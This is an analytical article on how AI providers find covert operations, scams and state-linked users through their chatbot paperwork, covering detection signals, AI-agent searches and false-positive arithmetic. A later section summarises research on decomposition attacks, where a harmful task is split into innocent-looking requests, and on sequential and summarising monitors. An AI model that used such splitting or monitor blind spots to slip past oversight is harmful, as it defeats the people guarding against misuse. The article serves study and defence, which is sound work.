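Without the word "kill", though, the report would look much like an ordinary sales spreadsheet. Companies that sell expensive things keep a list of prospects, with a salesman and an expected sum next to each name. OpenAI compared the scam's workflow to a cold-calling sales programme.

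The figures need some care as well. A "kill" value is a forecast, so adding up the column would show what the scammers hoped to take, not what they took. OpenAI wrote that the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. It also wrote that its main evidence was the scammers' own inputs, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, and that it could not verify these claims. In one letter the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim to correct an invented data error. (OpenAI's caption converts this to 12,000 dollars, but it was worth about 1,200.)

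A few users in the same network were frank about their jobs. Some, for example, gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. This would be weak evidence if it came from an unconnected account, because the American tax authority expects people to declare illegal income, and a law student or someone joking might ask how a scammer files a return. In Date Bait it was stronger evidence because it fitted everything else the accounts were doing.

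Signs of payment also appeared in "Sponsored Discontent", a likely Chinese operation that OpenAI described in February 2025. Its users wrote English comments attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia, and long Spanish articles criticising the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles. The users also asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. One published article was labelled "sponsored", so the users may have been paying for space. An employee who had bought an ordinary advertisement could need the same translation for an expenses claim. The receipts help to explain how the articles got into the press, but they don't show whether the articles were deceptive.

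### Sales pitches and proposals

Sellers have to explain their services to strangers, so a sales pitch often describes an operation more fully than an internal message would. "Fish Food" involved ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user asked ChatGPT for an English translation of a list of services that Rybar could offer unnamed clients. The list included management of X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media, and a network of accounts to amplify the material.

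The same user asked for edits to a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa that would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other prompts were about an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and a campaign in Madagascar that might involve inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000.

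None of this appeared in the posts that OpenAI had matched to the accounts, which mostly praised Russia and criticised Ukraine. OpenAI also found no activity on the ground in Africa that fitted the proposals. They are evidence of what Rybar's associates wanted to sell, but nobody has shown that a client bought it. A London communications consultancy might well offer some of the same services, such as running a client's accounts and placing paid articles, but it would be unlikely to offer to inflame protests.

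In "High Five", Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to write bulk comments praising President Marcos and criticising his vice-president. It also used ChatGPT to write pitches for the campaign, in which it claimed to have created five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda. OpenAI could check this claim directly, and it found the five channels, all posting the same videos with different captions. Dozens of near-empty accounts replied to the videos with comments the company had generated. Some requests from the same ChatGPT accounts were for ordinary commercial marketing, so similar pitches can be innocent.

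Sales material can exaggerate an operation's size, however. "VAGue Focus", probably from China, used fake media and consulting firms to approach people who might have useful information. Its users generated text resembling marketing material, claiming to use machine learning and automated data collection to find influential people online. According to OpenAI, they also claimed to run "fake social media campaigns and social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources". OpenAI did find activity of this kind, but it amounted to nine X accounts and one website, so the pitch was probably misleading about the scale of the work.

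Several of the Chinese proposals concerned surveillance tools. In February 2025 OpenAI exposed a group of accounts it called "Peer Review". Their users had ChatGPT write detailed descriptions, resembling sales pitches, of the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to these descriptions, the tool collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Reddit, looking particularly for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that the findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in countries such as Germany, Britain and the United States.

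The tool apparently did not run on OpenAI's models. Another account in the group used ChatGPT to fix code for it, and the code most often named a model made by Meta. OpenAI therefore learned about the surveillance tool from its brochure and from requests to fix its code. OpenAI could not verify the brochure or find out whether anyone had used the code. But the code is better evidence than the brochure alone, because it shows that somebody was trying to build the tool.

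OpenAI reported more proposals in October 2025. According to Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT*, one user wanted help with promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would search sites such as X, Facebook and TikTok for political, ethnic or religious content that its operator specified. Another request was for help drafting a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

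OpenAI has described the people behind the October requests with varying confidence. Its original case study, *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), describes them as individuals "apparently linked to PRC government entities". Eight months later, OpenAI wrote that "Chinese government entities" had asked for help with the early warning proposal. It cited no new evidence for dropping "apparently" or for attributing the request to the entities themselves.

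The users behind "Tech and Tariffs", who wrote comments and cartoons against American technology policy, asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system to monitor public opinion. The system was meant to automatically collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, download their videos for analysis and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect the data.

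The users were still asking what a working system might look like, so the request revealed little about one. It was more useful when read with their other requests, which included risk assessments of protests, petitioners, school bullying, traffic enforcement and crowd movements in Shanghai. This mixture was one reason OpenAI suspected a connection with China's public security system. OpenAI had a stake in this case too, because it linked the users' X accounts to others spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT data.

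Companies have sold "social listening" tools to ordinary businesses for years. A shoe company might want to know who is complaining about its shoes, and a city's emergency office might want warning of a dangerous crowd. The technical description of such a tool can be almost identical to that of the tool in Peer Review. To tell them apart, a reader has to know whom the tool will watch and who will receive the results, but whoever writes the proposal can easily leave both out.

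### Recruitment

Recruitment is a borderline case of administrative use, because the recruit is sometimes also the target. One example is "Silver Lining Playbook", a small set of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users drafted emails in English from a supposed Hong Kong company, Nimbus Hub Consulting, to American state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance, offering paid consultations on policy. They asked ChatGPT for drafts that would establish the firm's credentials, flatter the recipient's background in public service, promise bonuses while staying vague about the work, and move the conversation quickly to WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams.

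OpenAI acknowledged that the requests "sometimes resembled plausible recruitment invitation drafting". Headhunters also flatter people and ask for a call. OpenAI suggested that genuine recruiters usually screen people more slowly and provide a clear job title, a credible employer and a link to a real vacancy. But a small consultancy that wants an hour of a retired official's time may have no vacancy to link to.

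Other details made the innocent reading less likely:

- The users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters of the mainland, although Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones.
- One account drafted an email from a representative of a different organisation, in Shanghai.
- The users asked where American federal offices were and which states had the most federal officials.
- One user wanted to install software for swapping faces in live video.

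Together, these details indicate a possible attempt to recruit sources, and OpenAI claimed no more than that. It did not know whether the users had sent the emails or received any replies. The VAGue Focus users were less careful. They had ChatGPT translate instructions to offer 2,000 dollars an hour for an interview about American economic policy, which is unusual but could be legitimate. They also had it translate offers to pay for classified documents, which no legitimate recruiter would make.

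In the North Korean IT worker scheme, the operators are the ones applying for jobs. North Korea has for years placed people in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the state. OpenAI has twice described accounts whose users behaved like these workers, though it could not determine their location or nationality. In February 2025 it wrote that they had used ChatGPT to write CVs and cover letters for invented applicants and to invent referees for them. They also wrote posts to recruit Americans who would keep a company laptop at home or lend their identity for a background check.

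Once hired, the workers used ChatGPT for job tasks such as writing code and messaging colleagues. They also asked it for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, worked strange hours or logged in from countries their employer did not allow.

In June 2025 OpenAI described two kinds of user in the organisation behind such applicants. One group, which it took to be the core operators, automated the writing of CVs, looked into building tools to track applications, and wrote job advertisements for contractors. The other group seemed to be the contractors, some of them possibly in Africa. They completed applications and drafted messages asking about their payments and the identities they were supposed to use. An employer who received one of the CVs would have seen only a promising applicant. OpenAI observed that using AI at every step had probably made the operators more efficient,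 but had also "increased their exposure".

Tailoring a CV to a job advertisement is one of the most ordinary uses of a chatbot. Requests for CVs for many different people may come from a careers adviser, and requests for excuses to keep a camera off may come from a shy employee. It is hard to think of an honest job that involves writing CVs for invented people and inventing their referees.

### What Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have disclosed

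For more than two years, most such detail came from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is almost as detailed as OpenAI's reporting. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called it Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse.

One of Anthropic's cases closely resembles Dark Clark, so two providers have now seen Russian operators use a chatbot to manage staff. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, produced pro-Russian material for a local radio station. The user had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with job descriptions, a scoring system and a three-strikes dismissal procedure. The user then scored the staff's articles and asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire.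 When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the user gave the weighting a neutral name and kept using it. Anthropic linked this person to Politology, the Russian network whose stunts Dark Clark's operators claimed as their own.

Anthropic also found three Iranian operations that used Claude as their "main administrative and operational layer", for plans, manuals and ministerial documents. The users disguised their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route traffic through other countries. They then told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their role was.

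Other cases match OpenAI's findings on proposals. A Turkish company built a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X, and sought a contract with the country's communications regulator. Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. A user in China drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at government clients, as the Peer Review users had. The same user wrote messages in Syrian Arabic to people who might inform on Uyghur units of the Syrian army for money. Anthropic concluded, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor working for Chinese state security.

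A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers of goods such as magnetometers, solar cells and oxygen systems for aircrew, and to write requests for quotes. Anthropic wrote that each request seemed "individually mundane". But the user also had Claude write briefings to a director, explaining how to route goods through a third country to avoid European trade controls.

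In another case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users who thought everyone on the apps was human. Claude's instructions looked like those of a normal role-playing service, and Anthropic wrote that nobody could see the deception or the money-making from a single conversation. Date Bait also used a chatbot to talk to its victims, but its staff pasted their financial accounts into ChatGPT as well.

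Microsoft's disclosures overlap with OpenAI's mainly on North Korean workers. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes how AI helps two groups of them, which it calls Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, invent identities and stay in their jobs at low cost. CyberScoop reported that Jasper Sleet had used a face-swapping application to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents, sometimes using the same generated photograph for several people. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) dates the workers' use of AI to 2024. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) has a chapter on the North Korean workers, and Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) noted that their targets included Fortune 500 companies.

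The companies agree about how these workers behave, but OpenAI identified its accounts partly because their behavior matched what Microsoft and Google had already described. Its findings therefore support that description less strongly than an independent discovery would.

Google has published the least about office work. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, draws on the company's work for hacked organisations as well as on Gemini, its chatbot, and deals chiefly with cyberattacks. In November 2025 Google described North Korean, Iranian and Chinese groups using Gemini at every stage of an attack. In February 2026 it wrote that government-backed hackers relied on language models for technical research, choosing targets and writing deceptive emails. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's, since both companies see hostile groups using chatbots for routine work, but they include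 much less about supervisors, wages and clients.

The first such disclosure, which OpenAI and Microsoft made jointly in February 2024, gave even less detail. It described five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft published its half as *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024). The groups had mostly wanted research, translation and help with code, and neither company said much about how the groups organised their work.

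### Which requests are enough on their own?

A few of these requests describe the wrongdoing explicitly. Examples include a list of "kill" values, an offer to buy classified documents, a plan to inflame protests in another country and a briefing on how to get round trade controls. Any one of them gives an investigator good reason to look further, even if the account has done nothing else.

But the text doesn't show that the user is one of the people it describes. A police officer in Jakarta who had seized a scam centre's computers might paste the same "kill" list into ChatGPT for translation, and a journalist might do the same with a leaked proposal. Even for these requests, an investigator needs some sign that the user is doing the operation's work, such as a series of new reports over several weeks or messages that the user is about to send.

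Most of the other requests reveal very little alone, because translated shift instructions, receipts, a consulting offer, a CV and a description of a monitoring tool all have common innocent explanations. They became useful when investigators could connect them to other evidence, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist, five TikTok channels that match a pitch, or several invented applicants with invented referees.

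The two kinds of request often come from the same user, and one document can change how investigators interpret all the others. In the Moscow case, a request for a quote on German magnetometers, supposedly for biomedical work, looks like ordinary purchasing until they read the briefing to the director.

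## How does a provider find these accounts?

A list of receipts or a translated shift plan is useful only once somebody at the provider is looking at the account it came from. Providers publish far more about what they found than about how they found it. At OpenAI's June 2026 event, a member of the audience asked which signals and detection models the company could describe. The investigator who answered said his team had to be careful about explaining exactly how it detects. Outsiders have to piece the procedure together from public talks and from remarks in case studies, most of which come from OpenAI. It looks roughly like this:

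1. Investigators get a lead, such as a tip from another company.
2. They search for activity that resembles it.
3. AI agents sort the results and discard the weakest.
4. Investigators link accounts that seem to belong together.
5. A person studies the cluster in detail, using both the provider's records and the open internet.
6. The investigator presents the case to colleagues and asks for approval.
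7. The provider bans the accounts.

The order isn't strict. For example, an investigator may come across a second cluster while studying the first, and the lead may itself come from an automated search.

### Where leads come from

Some leads come from other companies. In late 2024 OpenAI disrupted a romance-scam centre in Cambodia whose staff used ChatGPT to write flirtatious comments, some of which appeared on Facebook. OpenAI told Meta what it knew. Nimmo said Meta then took down far more than OpenAI had reported and sent back information that helped OpenAI find more scam centres. Meta could see the fake profiles and the people they contacted, while OpenAI could see what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

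Security companies' published research can also help a provider find these accounts. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

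Banned operators sometimes come back, and they are much easier to find the second time if the investigator knows their habits. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes "Stop News", a probably Russian operation that ran websites posing as news outlets. Its users returned after a ban, and OpenAI caught them again.

Investigators also look for operations that would serve a government's likely goals. Zhang said they have to imagine themselves as a Russian intelligence officer or a Chinese public security officer, each with his own goals. When the Chinese Communist Party made AI a strategic priority in its October 2025 plans, his team was not surprised to find Chinese operations interfering in the American debate about AI. This is a sensible way to search a huge amount of data, but investigators will tend to find the operations they expect, and a campaign by a government that nobody suspects may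 go unnoticed for longer. Nimmo said, however, that quite a few of the operations his team exposed had never been reported before.

### What the signals are worth

OpenAI's investigators have named four kinds of signal: the language of the prompts, the user's time zone, the subjects the user keeps returning to, and whatever else the user tells the model about themselves. They also use signals they don't describe.

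None of the four signals is strong evidence on its own. Millions of people outside China write in Chinese. An account that is busy during Beijing office hours could belong to someone in Singapore, Taipei, Manila or Perth, which share Beijing's time zone. People who harass politicians ask about them, but so do journalists, academics and dissidents. A user who claims to work for a propaganda department may be joking or writing a novel.

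Combining signals adds less evidence when several of them reflect the same fact. OpenAI's June 2026 report notes that the users in both of its Chinese clusters wrote in simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. A student in Shanghai who wants help with her physics homework would also write in simplified Chinese, keep Beijing hours, and need a VPN, since OpenAI does not allow access from China. Together, these three signals suggest only that she is in China.

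A combination of traits is more useful when an ordinary user is unlikely to have all of them. Nimmo described a typical Chinese operation as people in mainland China who prompt in their own language, while the social media accounts they run pose as Americans and post in English about very specific political topics. In some operations, the accounts do almost nothing else. A student in Shanghai might well ask for a tweet in English, but would have little reason to want it in the voice of an American pensioner.

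The "Silver Lining Playbook" accounts, whose users wrote to American officials as a Hong Kong consultancy, are a harder example. According to OpenAI, they were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. This is weak evidence about whether the firm was genuine, because Hong Kong is in the same time zone. The users' request for help with face-swapping software gave more reason to doubt that it was.

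Users' statements about themselves can be the most informative signal, if they are true. One user in the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Researchers also use the term, but usually for accounts that other people run.

A combination can also change an investigator's mind about who is responsible. Stop News mostly followed the Russian government's line, praising Russia's role in Africa and attacking France's. But OpenAI (2025) found that the operation's users also produced advertisements for Russian companies, including unlicensed online gambling. A public relations firm with several clients might easily do both kinds of work, whereas a state agency would have little reason to advertise gambling. At OpenAI's October 2025 event, Nimmo warned against assuming that a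 government runs every operation that serves its interests.

Many signals stop working after a while. In late 2023, investigators could find fake social media accounts by searching for the phrase "as an AI language model", which careless operators had copied from a chatbot's reply. Then the phrase became a joke, and so many real people posted it that the search stopped working. But operators can also create new signals. As Nimmo put it, "Whenever you're trying to hide a signal, you're creating another one by mistake." Around 2018, for example, operators began using AI-generated faces as profile pictures, which defeated the usual method of searching for the stolen original. Within about a week, Nimmo and other researchers noticed that the eyes in these pictures were always in the same position, and one of his colleagues built a tool to detect them. Because many signals are short-lived, a provider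 has a fair reason to keep its current ones secret, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether they are any good.

### What AI agents changed

Nimmo recalled that he and Zhang once had to know exactly what they were looking for, such as a particular piece of text, an image or a meme. If they searched for something that just looked a bit like Spamouflage, the Chinese network of fake accounts, perhaps 99% of the results would be *false positives*, meaning innocent accounts wrongly marked as hostile. The figure was his rough impression of noise on the internet in general, not a measured error rate for searches of ChatGPT accounts.

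Investigators now describe roughly what they are looking for, and AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks on their own, search for it. A second set of agents then checks the findings and discards those that look like false positives. People see only the cases in which the agents are most confident.

This kind of search should suit paperwork particularly well. Fake posts often share a hashtag or slogan that an investigator can search for, but a status report may have no distinctive phrase, or none known outside the organisation. An investigator could still describe the report, for instance as a regular update to a superior about comments posted under false names. An agent could then recognise such a document in Chinese, Russian or Spanish, however it is worded. OpenAI hasn't said whether it searches for reports in this way.

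The agents also run overnight. One investigator at the OpenAI event, apparently Zhang, said that Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, was going through the company's data as he spoke. It flags accounts and networks that seem high-risk or match the profile of a likely hostile group. By morning, he may have five potential cases to review.

Agents help with the later steps too. Nimmo might give Codex an analysis that takes a couple of hours and work on another investigation in the meantime. When OpenAI investigated the private company behind "Data Center Bandwagon", an investigator gave Codex the company's name, had it search Chinese-language sources, and got back a background report in English to share with colleagues.

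Nimmo said that all this had made his team "orders of magnitude better" at detection, but the talk included no figures to check this. It would help to know how many of the five morning cases turn out to be real, and how many real cases the second set of agents discards. OpenAI may not know the second number, because investigators who see only the surviving cases wouldn't notice mistakes among the discarded ones. People could estimate it by reading a random sample of the discarded cases. The two sets of agents may also make the same mistakes, especially if they run on the same model and work from the same description.

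### How investigators link accounts

Investigators often start with one account and have to decide which others belong with it. A shared registration detail, like the email address in the phishing case, is strong evidence, but often there isn't one, and investigators have to rely on what the users produced and where it ended up.

In "Trolling Stone", the operation that defended an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina, the ChatGPT users were thousands of miles apart and wrote in different languages, but their work appeared on the same websites. Sometimes different accounts generated the comments under a single post. On 26 October 2025, a Russian-speaking user edited an article attacking *Rolling Stone*'s coverage, and several news sites published it the next day. Another user in the network then generated a Facebook comment that linked to the article.

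Matching text doesn't always show who runs an account, however. In "Fish Food", the operation linked to the Russian network Rybar, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and six X accounts posted one each. Four Telegram accounts posted comments from another batch, and two of them quoted posts by the others. Coincidence can't explain these matches, but OpenAI could not establish how the text had reached the accounts, some of which also seem to have posted material that its models hadn't written. The ChatGPT user may have controlled all the accounts or supplied text to other people who did.

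Links between social media accounts require even more judgement. OpenAI investigated whether the X accounts in "Tech and Tariffs" belonged with a second set of accounts, which falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had leaked. None of the second set appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not link them by matching posts to model output. But they repeatedly interacted with the first set, and one of them reposted something that a "Tech and Tariffs" user had generated. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same tweet by an unrelated person within a few hours. OpenAI checked everybody who had quoted that tweet. All the accounts dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appeared to have suspended them independently. OpenAI judged that the two sets were likely part of the same network.

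One of the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts had posted images of President Marcos of the Philippines that had also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation, "Nine-emdash Line". OpenAI called this insufficient to establish a connection between the two operations. Anyone can copy a picture, so an investigator who treated every shared image as a link would end up grouping unrelated accounts together.

### The innocent explanation

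According to Nimmo's team, an investigator who suspects an account must also look for a competing explanation. The usual one is that someone is commenting on their own country's politics, for their own reasons, and wanted help with the wording.

Data Center Bandwagon shows how such a test might go. For example, a Chinese engineer in Ohio who is angry about his electricity bill and not confident in his English might write to ChatGPT in Chinese, ask for tweets in English about data centres, and attach a newspaper article about power prices. Those requests alone would not distinguish him from the operators. But he would be unlikely to keep Beijing office hours, and he would have no reason to pose as a student in one message and a mother in another. Nor would he have ChatGPT polish a work report about building trustworthy Facebook personas. Paperwork can matter so much at this step because the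 work report points to a covert operation, while an ordinary user could have asked for the same tweets. OpenAI hasn't published its own reasoning in this form.

The investigator then presents the evidence internally and explains why the activity breaks the rules. Colleagues check each other's work and follow up on anything that looks doubtful, and the investigator needs approval before the company acts. One of the speakers said that an investigator may be halfway through a case, realise that nothing in it violates the rules, and drop it. The agents therefore don't remove every false positive, although the team wants them to.

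Outsiders don't know who gives the approval, how often they refuse it, or how many cases investigators drop. The colleagues who challenge a case work for the same company as the investigators, use the same tools and probably share many of their expectations about Russia and China. They can catch a careless inference but are less likely to question an assumption the whole team makes.

Investigators use what they learn from one case to search for the next. Nimmo said that when his team sees operators do something new, it tries to make sure that the detection teams look for it and that the people who train the models take it into account.

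### Does paperwork start a case or only confirm it?

The eleven cases below are Sneer Review and the ten in OpenAI's reports of February, June and August 2026. OpenAI has said how the investigation began in only three of them.

| Operation | How the investigation began | Paperwork or similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review | Posts generated in bulk | Performance review |
| No Bell | Lead from Meta | A manager's notes on drafts |
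| International Burke Institute | AI-generated social media posts | Summaries of Telegram channels |
| "Cyber special operations" | Not stated | Status reports, a campaign plan |
| Date Bait | Not stated | Daily reports, accounts, translation |
| False Witness | Not stated | Little described |
| Silver Lining Playbook | Not stated | Recruitment emails |
| Trolling Stone | Not stated | Instructions to colleagues |
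| Fish Food | Not stated | Service list, proposals |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Not stated | Work reports |
| Tech and Tariffs | Not stated | Work reports, risk assessments |

In Sneer Review, as OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) makes clear, the paperwork came second.

The Burke Institute case, from August 2026, also began with posts. A group of users, very likely in Russia, had ChatGPT write comments promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be based in Israel. OpenAI followed the posts to the institute's website, which published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles there, supposedly by the institute's experts, and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One user had also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey,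 and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. The summaries look like administrative use, since somebody who runs a German channel from Russia may have to explain it to a person who doesn't read German. They helped OpenAI see how far the user's interests extended.

An outside lead may have helped OpenAI find the False Witness accounts. Their users posed as at least six fictitious law firms that promised to recover money for victims of earlier scams. The FBI and a real law firm whose name they used issued public warnings. OpenAI cites the warnings but doesn't say whether they led it to the accounts.

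Some of the other investigations probably didn't start from posts. The user who reported on "cyber special operations" mainly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, and none of the posts that OpenAI later found online appeared to come from its models. OpenAI hasn't said how it found the account, but it may have received a tip, or noticed the refused request to plan a campaign against Takaichi or the status reports themselves.

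The proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs is a purer example. Nimmo said at OpenAI's October 2025 event that the user had used ChatGPT only to draw up the documents. His team looked for signs that anybody had used OpenAI's models to build the system and found none. There were no posts to detect, so OpenAI either noticed the documents themselves or noticed something else about the account and then banned it because of the documents. Either way, OpenAI could act on an account whose known misuse consisted of paperwork.

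Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America, also consisted mostly of reports to a superior. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, thinks these reports helped expose it. He told Huo that the "underlings" had used AI as a shortcut, like many other people, but that "in this case it helped get them caught". His view is plausible given what OpenAI published, but he wasn't part of the investigation, and his comment leaves open whether the reports started the case or helped complete it.

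Investigations may start from paperwork more often if operations shrink. Nimmo said in June that a large operation running on AI creates a large signal, but the previous October he had said that the Chinese operations his team was finding had lately become smaller. A team that runs only a few accounts produces fewer posts for anyone to notice, but it may still have to write monthly reports for its managers.

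### Research on requests that look harmless one at a time

A related problem arises when a user splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025), presents a set of such tasks for answering questions, generating images and directing agents. On average, the split tasks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model.

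The researchers added a monitor, a second, cheaper model that keeps a history and evaluates each new request together with all the earlier ones. With carefully written instructions, it had a 93% success rate in defending against the attacks and outperformed o3-mini, a model designed for longer reasoning. Another paper from the same year, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* by Davis Brown and colleagues, provides a way to test such defences when the requests arrive as separate queries. It also concludes that defences that remember earlier queries are promising.

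These results support the idea that a model can recognise a purpose in a series of requests when no single request reveals it. They don't measure how well a provider would detect covert operations. In the experiments, anyone who puts the steps together can see the harmful purpose. But twenty reports on a social media campaign may still look like a marketing agency's work when read together, because they don't reveal that the campaign's accounts are fake. An operation's requests may also be spread over months and across several colleagues' chatbot accounts, so the monitor can judge them together only if somebody has already linked those accounts.

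*Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a method for longer histories. Anthropic designed the method for a version of Claude that can operate a computer, where some abuses are visible only across many interactions. For example, one click on an advertisement is normal, but thousands may indicate a click farm, a business that sells fake clicks. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, and a human reviewer reads the resulting overview to decide what to examine more closely.

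The same approach could help find accounts used for paperwork, since a reviewer would see a user's reports, translations and invented personas side by side. But every round of summarising loses detail, and the details mattered in several of the published cases. For example, a summary of Date Bait's daily reports might leave out the word "kill".

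## How many innocent people would such a search flag?

Very few chatbot users run covert operations, so it is hard to find the ones who do without also flagging innocent people. The *base rate* is the share of all accounts that are hostile. If it is tiny, even a filter that rarely makes mistakes will flag more innocent people than operators, because it checks so many more innocent people.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the effect. Let b be the base rate, h the share of hostile accounts that a filter flags, and f the share of innocent accounts that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged account is hostile is then:

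(h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

In other words, it is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags.

### A worked example

The inputs below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Only the number of users is close to a known figure. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT.

- The provider has one billion users, with one account each, and 10,000 of the accounts are hostile.
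- A first filter flags 80% of the hostile accounts and 0.1% of all the others.
- A second filter checks the flagged accounts. It keeps 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly passes 1% of the innocent ones.
- A human reviewer then confirms 90% of the remaining hostile accounts and 1% of the remaining innocent ones.

| Stage | Hostile accounts left | Innocent accounts left | Share that is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
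| Before the search | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first filter | 8,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.8% |
| After the second filter | 7,600 | about 10,000 | 43% |
| After human review | 6,840 | about 100 | 98.6% |

The first filter flags only one innocent person in a thousand, but more than 99% of the people it flags are innocent. Nimmo's impression is that older searches for suspicious content performed similarly.

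The later stages remove nearly all the false flags, but they also miss some operators. By the end, the search has missed 3,160 of the 10,000 operators, including 2,000 that the first filter never flagged. The provider could catch more of those 2,000 by loosening the first filter, but if it then flagged 1% of innocent users instead of 0.1%, the second filter would have to sort through ten million innocent accounts.

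The result also depends on how many hostile accounts there are, which nobody knows. With 1,000 instead of 10,000, the same three stages would end with 684 operators and still about 100 innocent people, so roughly one ban in eight would be a mistake.

A good lead helps because it raises the base rate. Suppose another company sends the provider a list of 200 accounts and 20 of them are hostile. The first filter would flag 16 of the 20 and probably none of the other 180. In practice it would do somewhat worse, because the innocent accounts on such a list would look more suspicious than most.

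### When the second filter repeats the first one's mistakes

The table assumes that the second filter is as accurate on the innocent accounts it receives as on any other innocent accounts. But the first filter flagged these accounts because something about them looked hostile, so a second filter that relies on the same signs will often wrongly flag them too.

Suppose it passes 20% of the innocent accounts instead of 1%. About 200,000 of them would reach the human reviewer, and about 2,000 would remain after review. The search would still catch 6,840 operators, but more than one in five of the final bans would fall on innocent people.

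In the first version, the second filter passes 95% of operators and 1% of innocent people, so passing it makes an account's odds of being hostile 95 times higher. In the second version, it passes 95% of operators and 20% of innocent people, so the odds rise less than fivefold. Someone who tested the filter on randomly chosen accounts might measure the 1% and miss the problem.

The reviewers would also have far more work. At OpenAI's June event, an investigator mentioned five potential cases each morning. At that rate, one person would review about 1,250 in a working year. If each case were a single account, reviewing the 17,600 accounts in the first version would take 14 investigators a year, and the second version would take about 166.

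Hurried reviewers make more mistakes, and a reviewer who reads only an agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistakes. If reviewers confirmed 10% of the 200,000 innocent accounts as operators, the provider would ban 20,000 innocent people, almost three for every operator.

Extra checks therefore help most when they use a different kind of evidence, such as the user's text appearing on a network of fake social media accounts, or phishing messages sent from the user's email address. A public relations officer with an odd writing style would be unlikely to be flagged by those checks too. But such evidence is scarcest when an account has been used only for paperwork. For example, the user who wanted a proposal for tracking Uyghurs' travel left no posts to find.

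### How common is the innocent version?

People often ask chatbots for the same kind of office help. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product up to July 2025. Writing was one of the three most common topics overall and the most common at work.

The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, reports that writing had fallen from 36% to 24% of messages but still made up about 40% of messages sent for work. In two-thirds of the writing tasks, users wanted ChatGPT to edit, critique or translate text they supplied. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is roughly 400 million such requests daily. Translation alone made up about 4.5% of messages, or more than 110 million a day.

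These shares have probably changed since then, but the tasks are still common. In August 2026 OpenAI listed the three leading uses as writing, practical guidance and looking for information. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials was still the most common work-related use on consumer plans, although its share had fallen. The company's figures leave out business accounts, so they understate how much office work people do with ChatGPT.

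All these figures are for messages, and a single user may send hundreds, so we can't tell from them how many people write reports to a boss. But if only 1% of a billion users did, that would be ten million people, or a thousand for every hostile account in the worked example.

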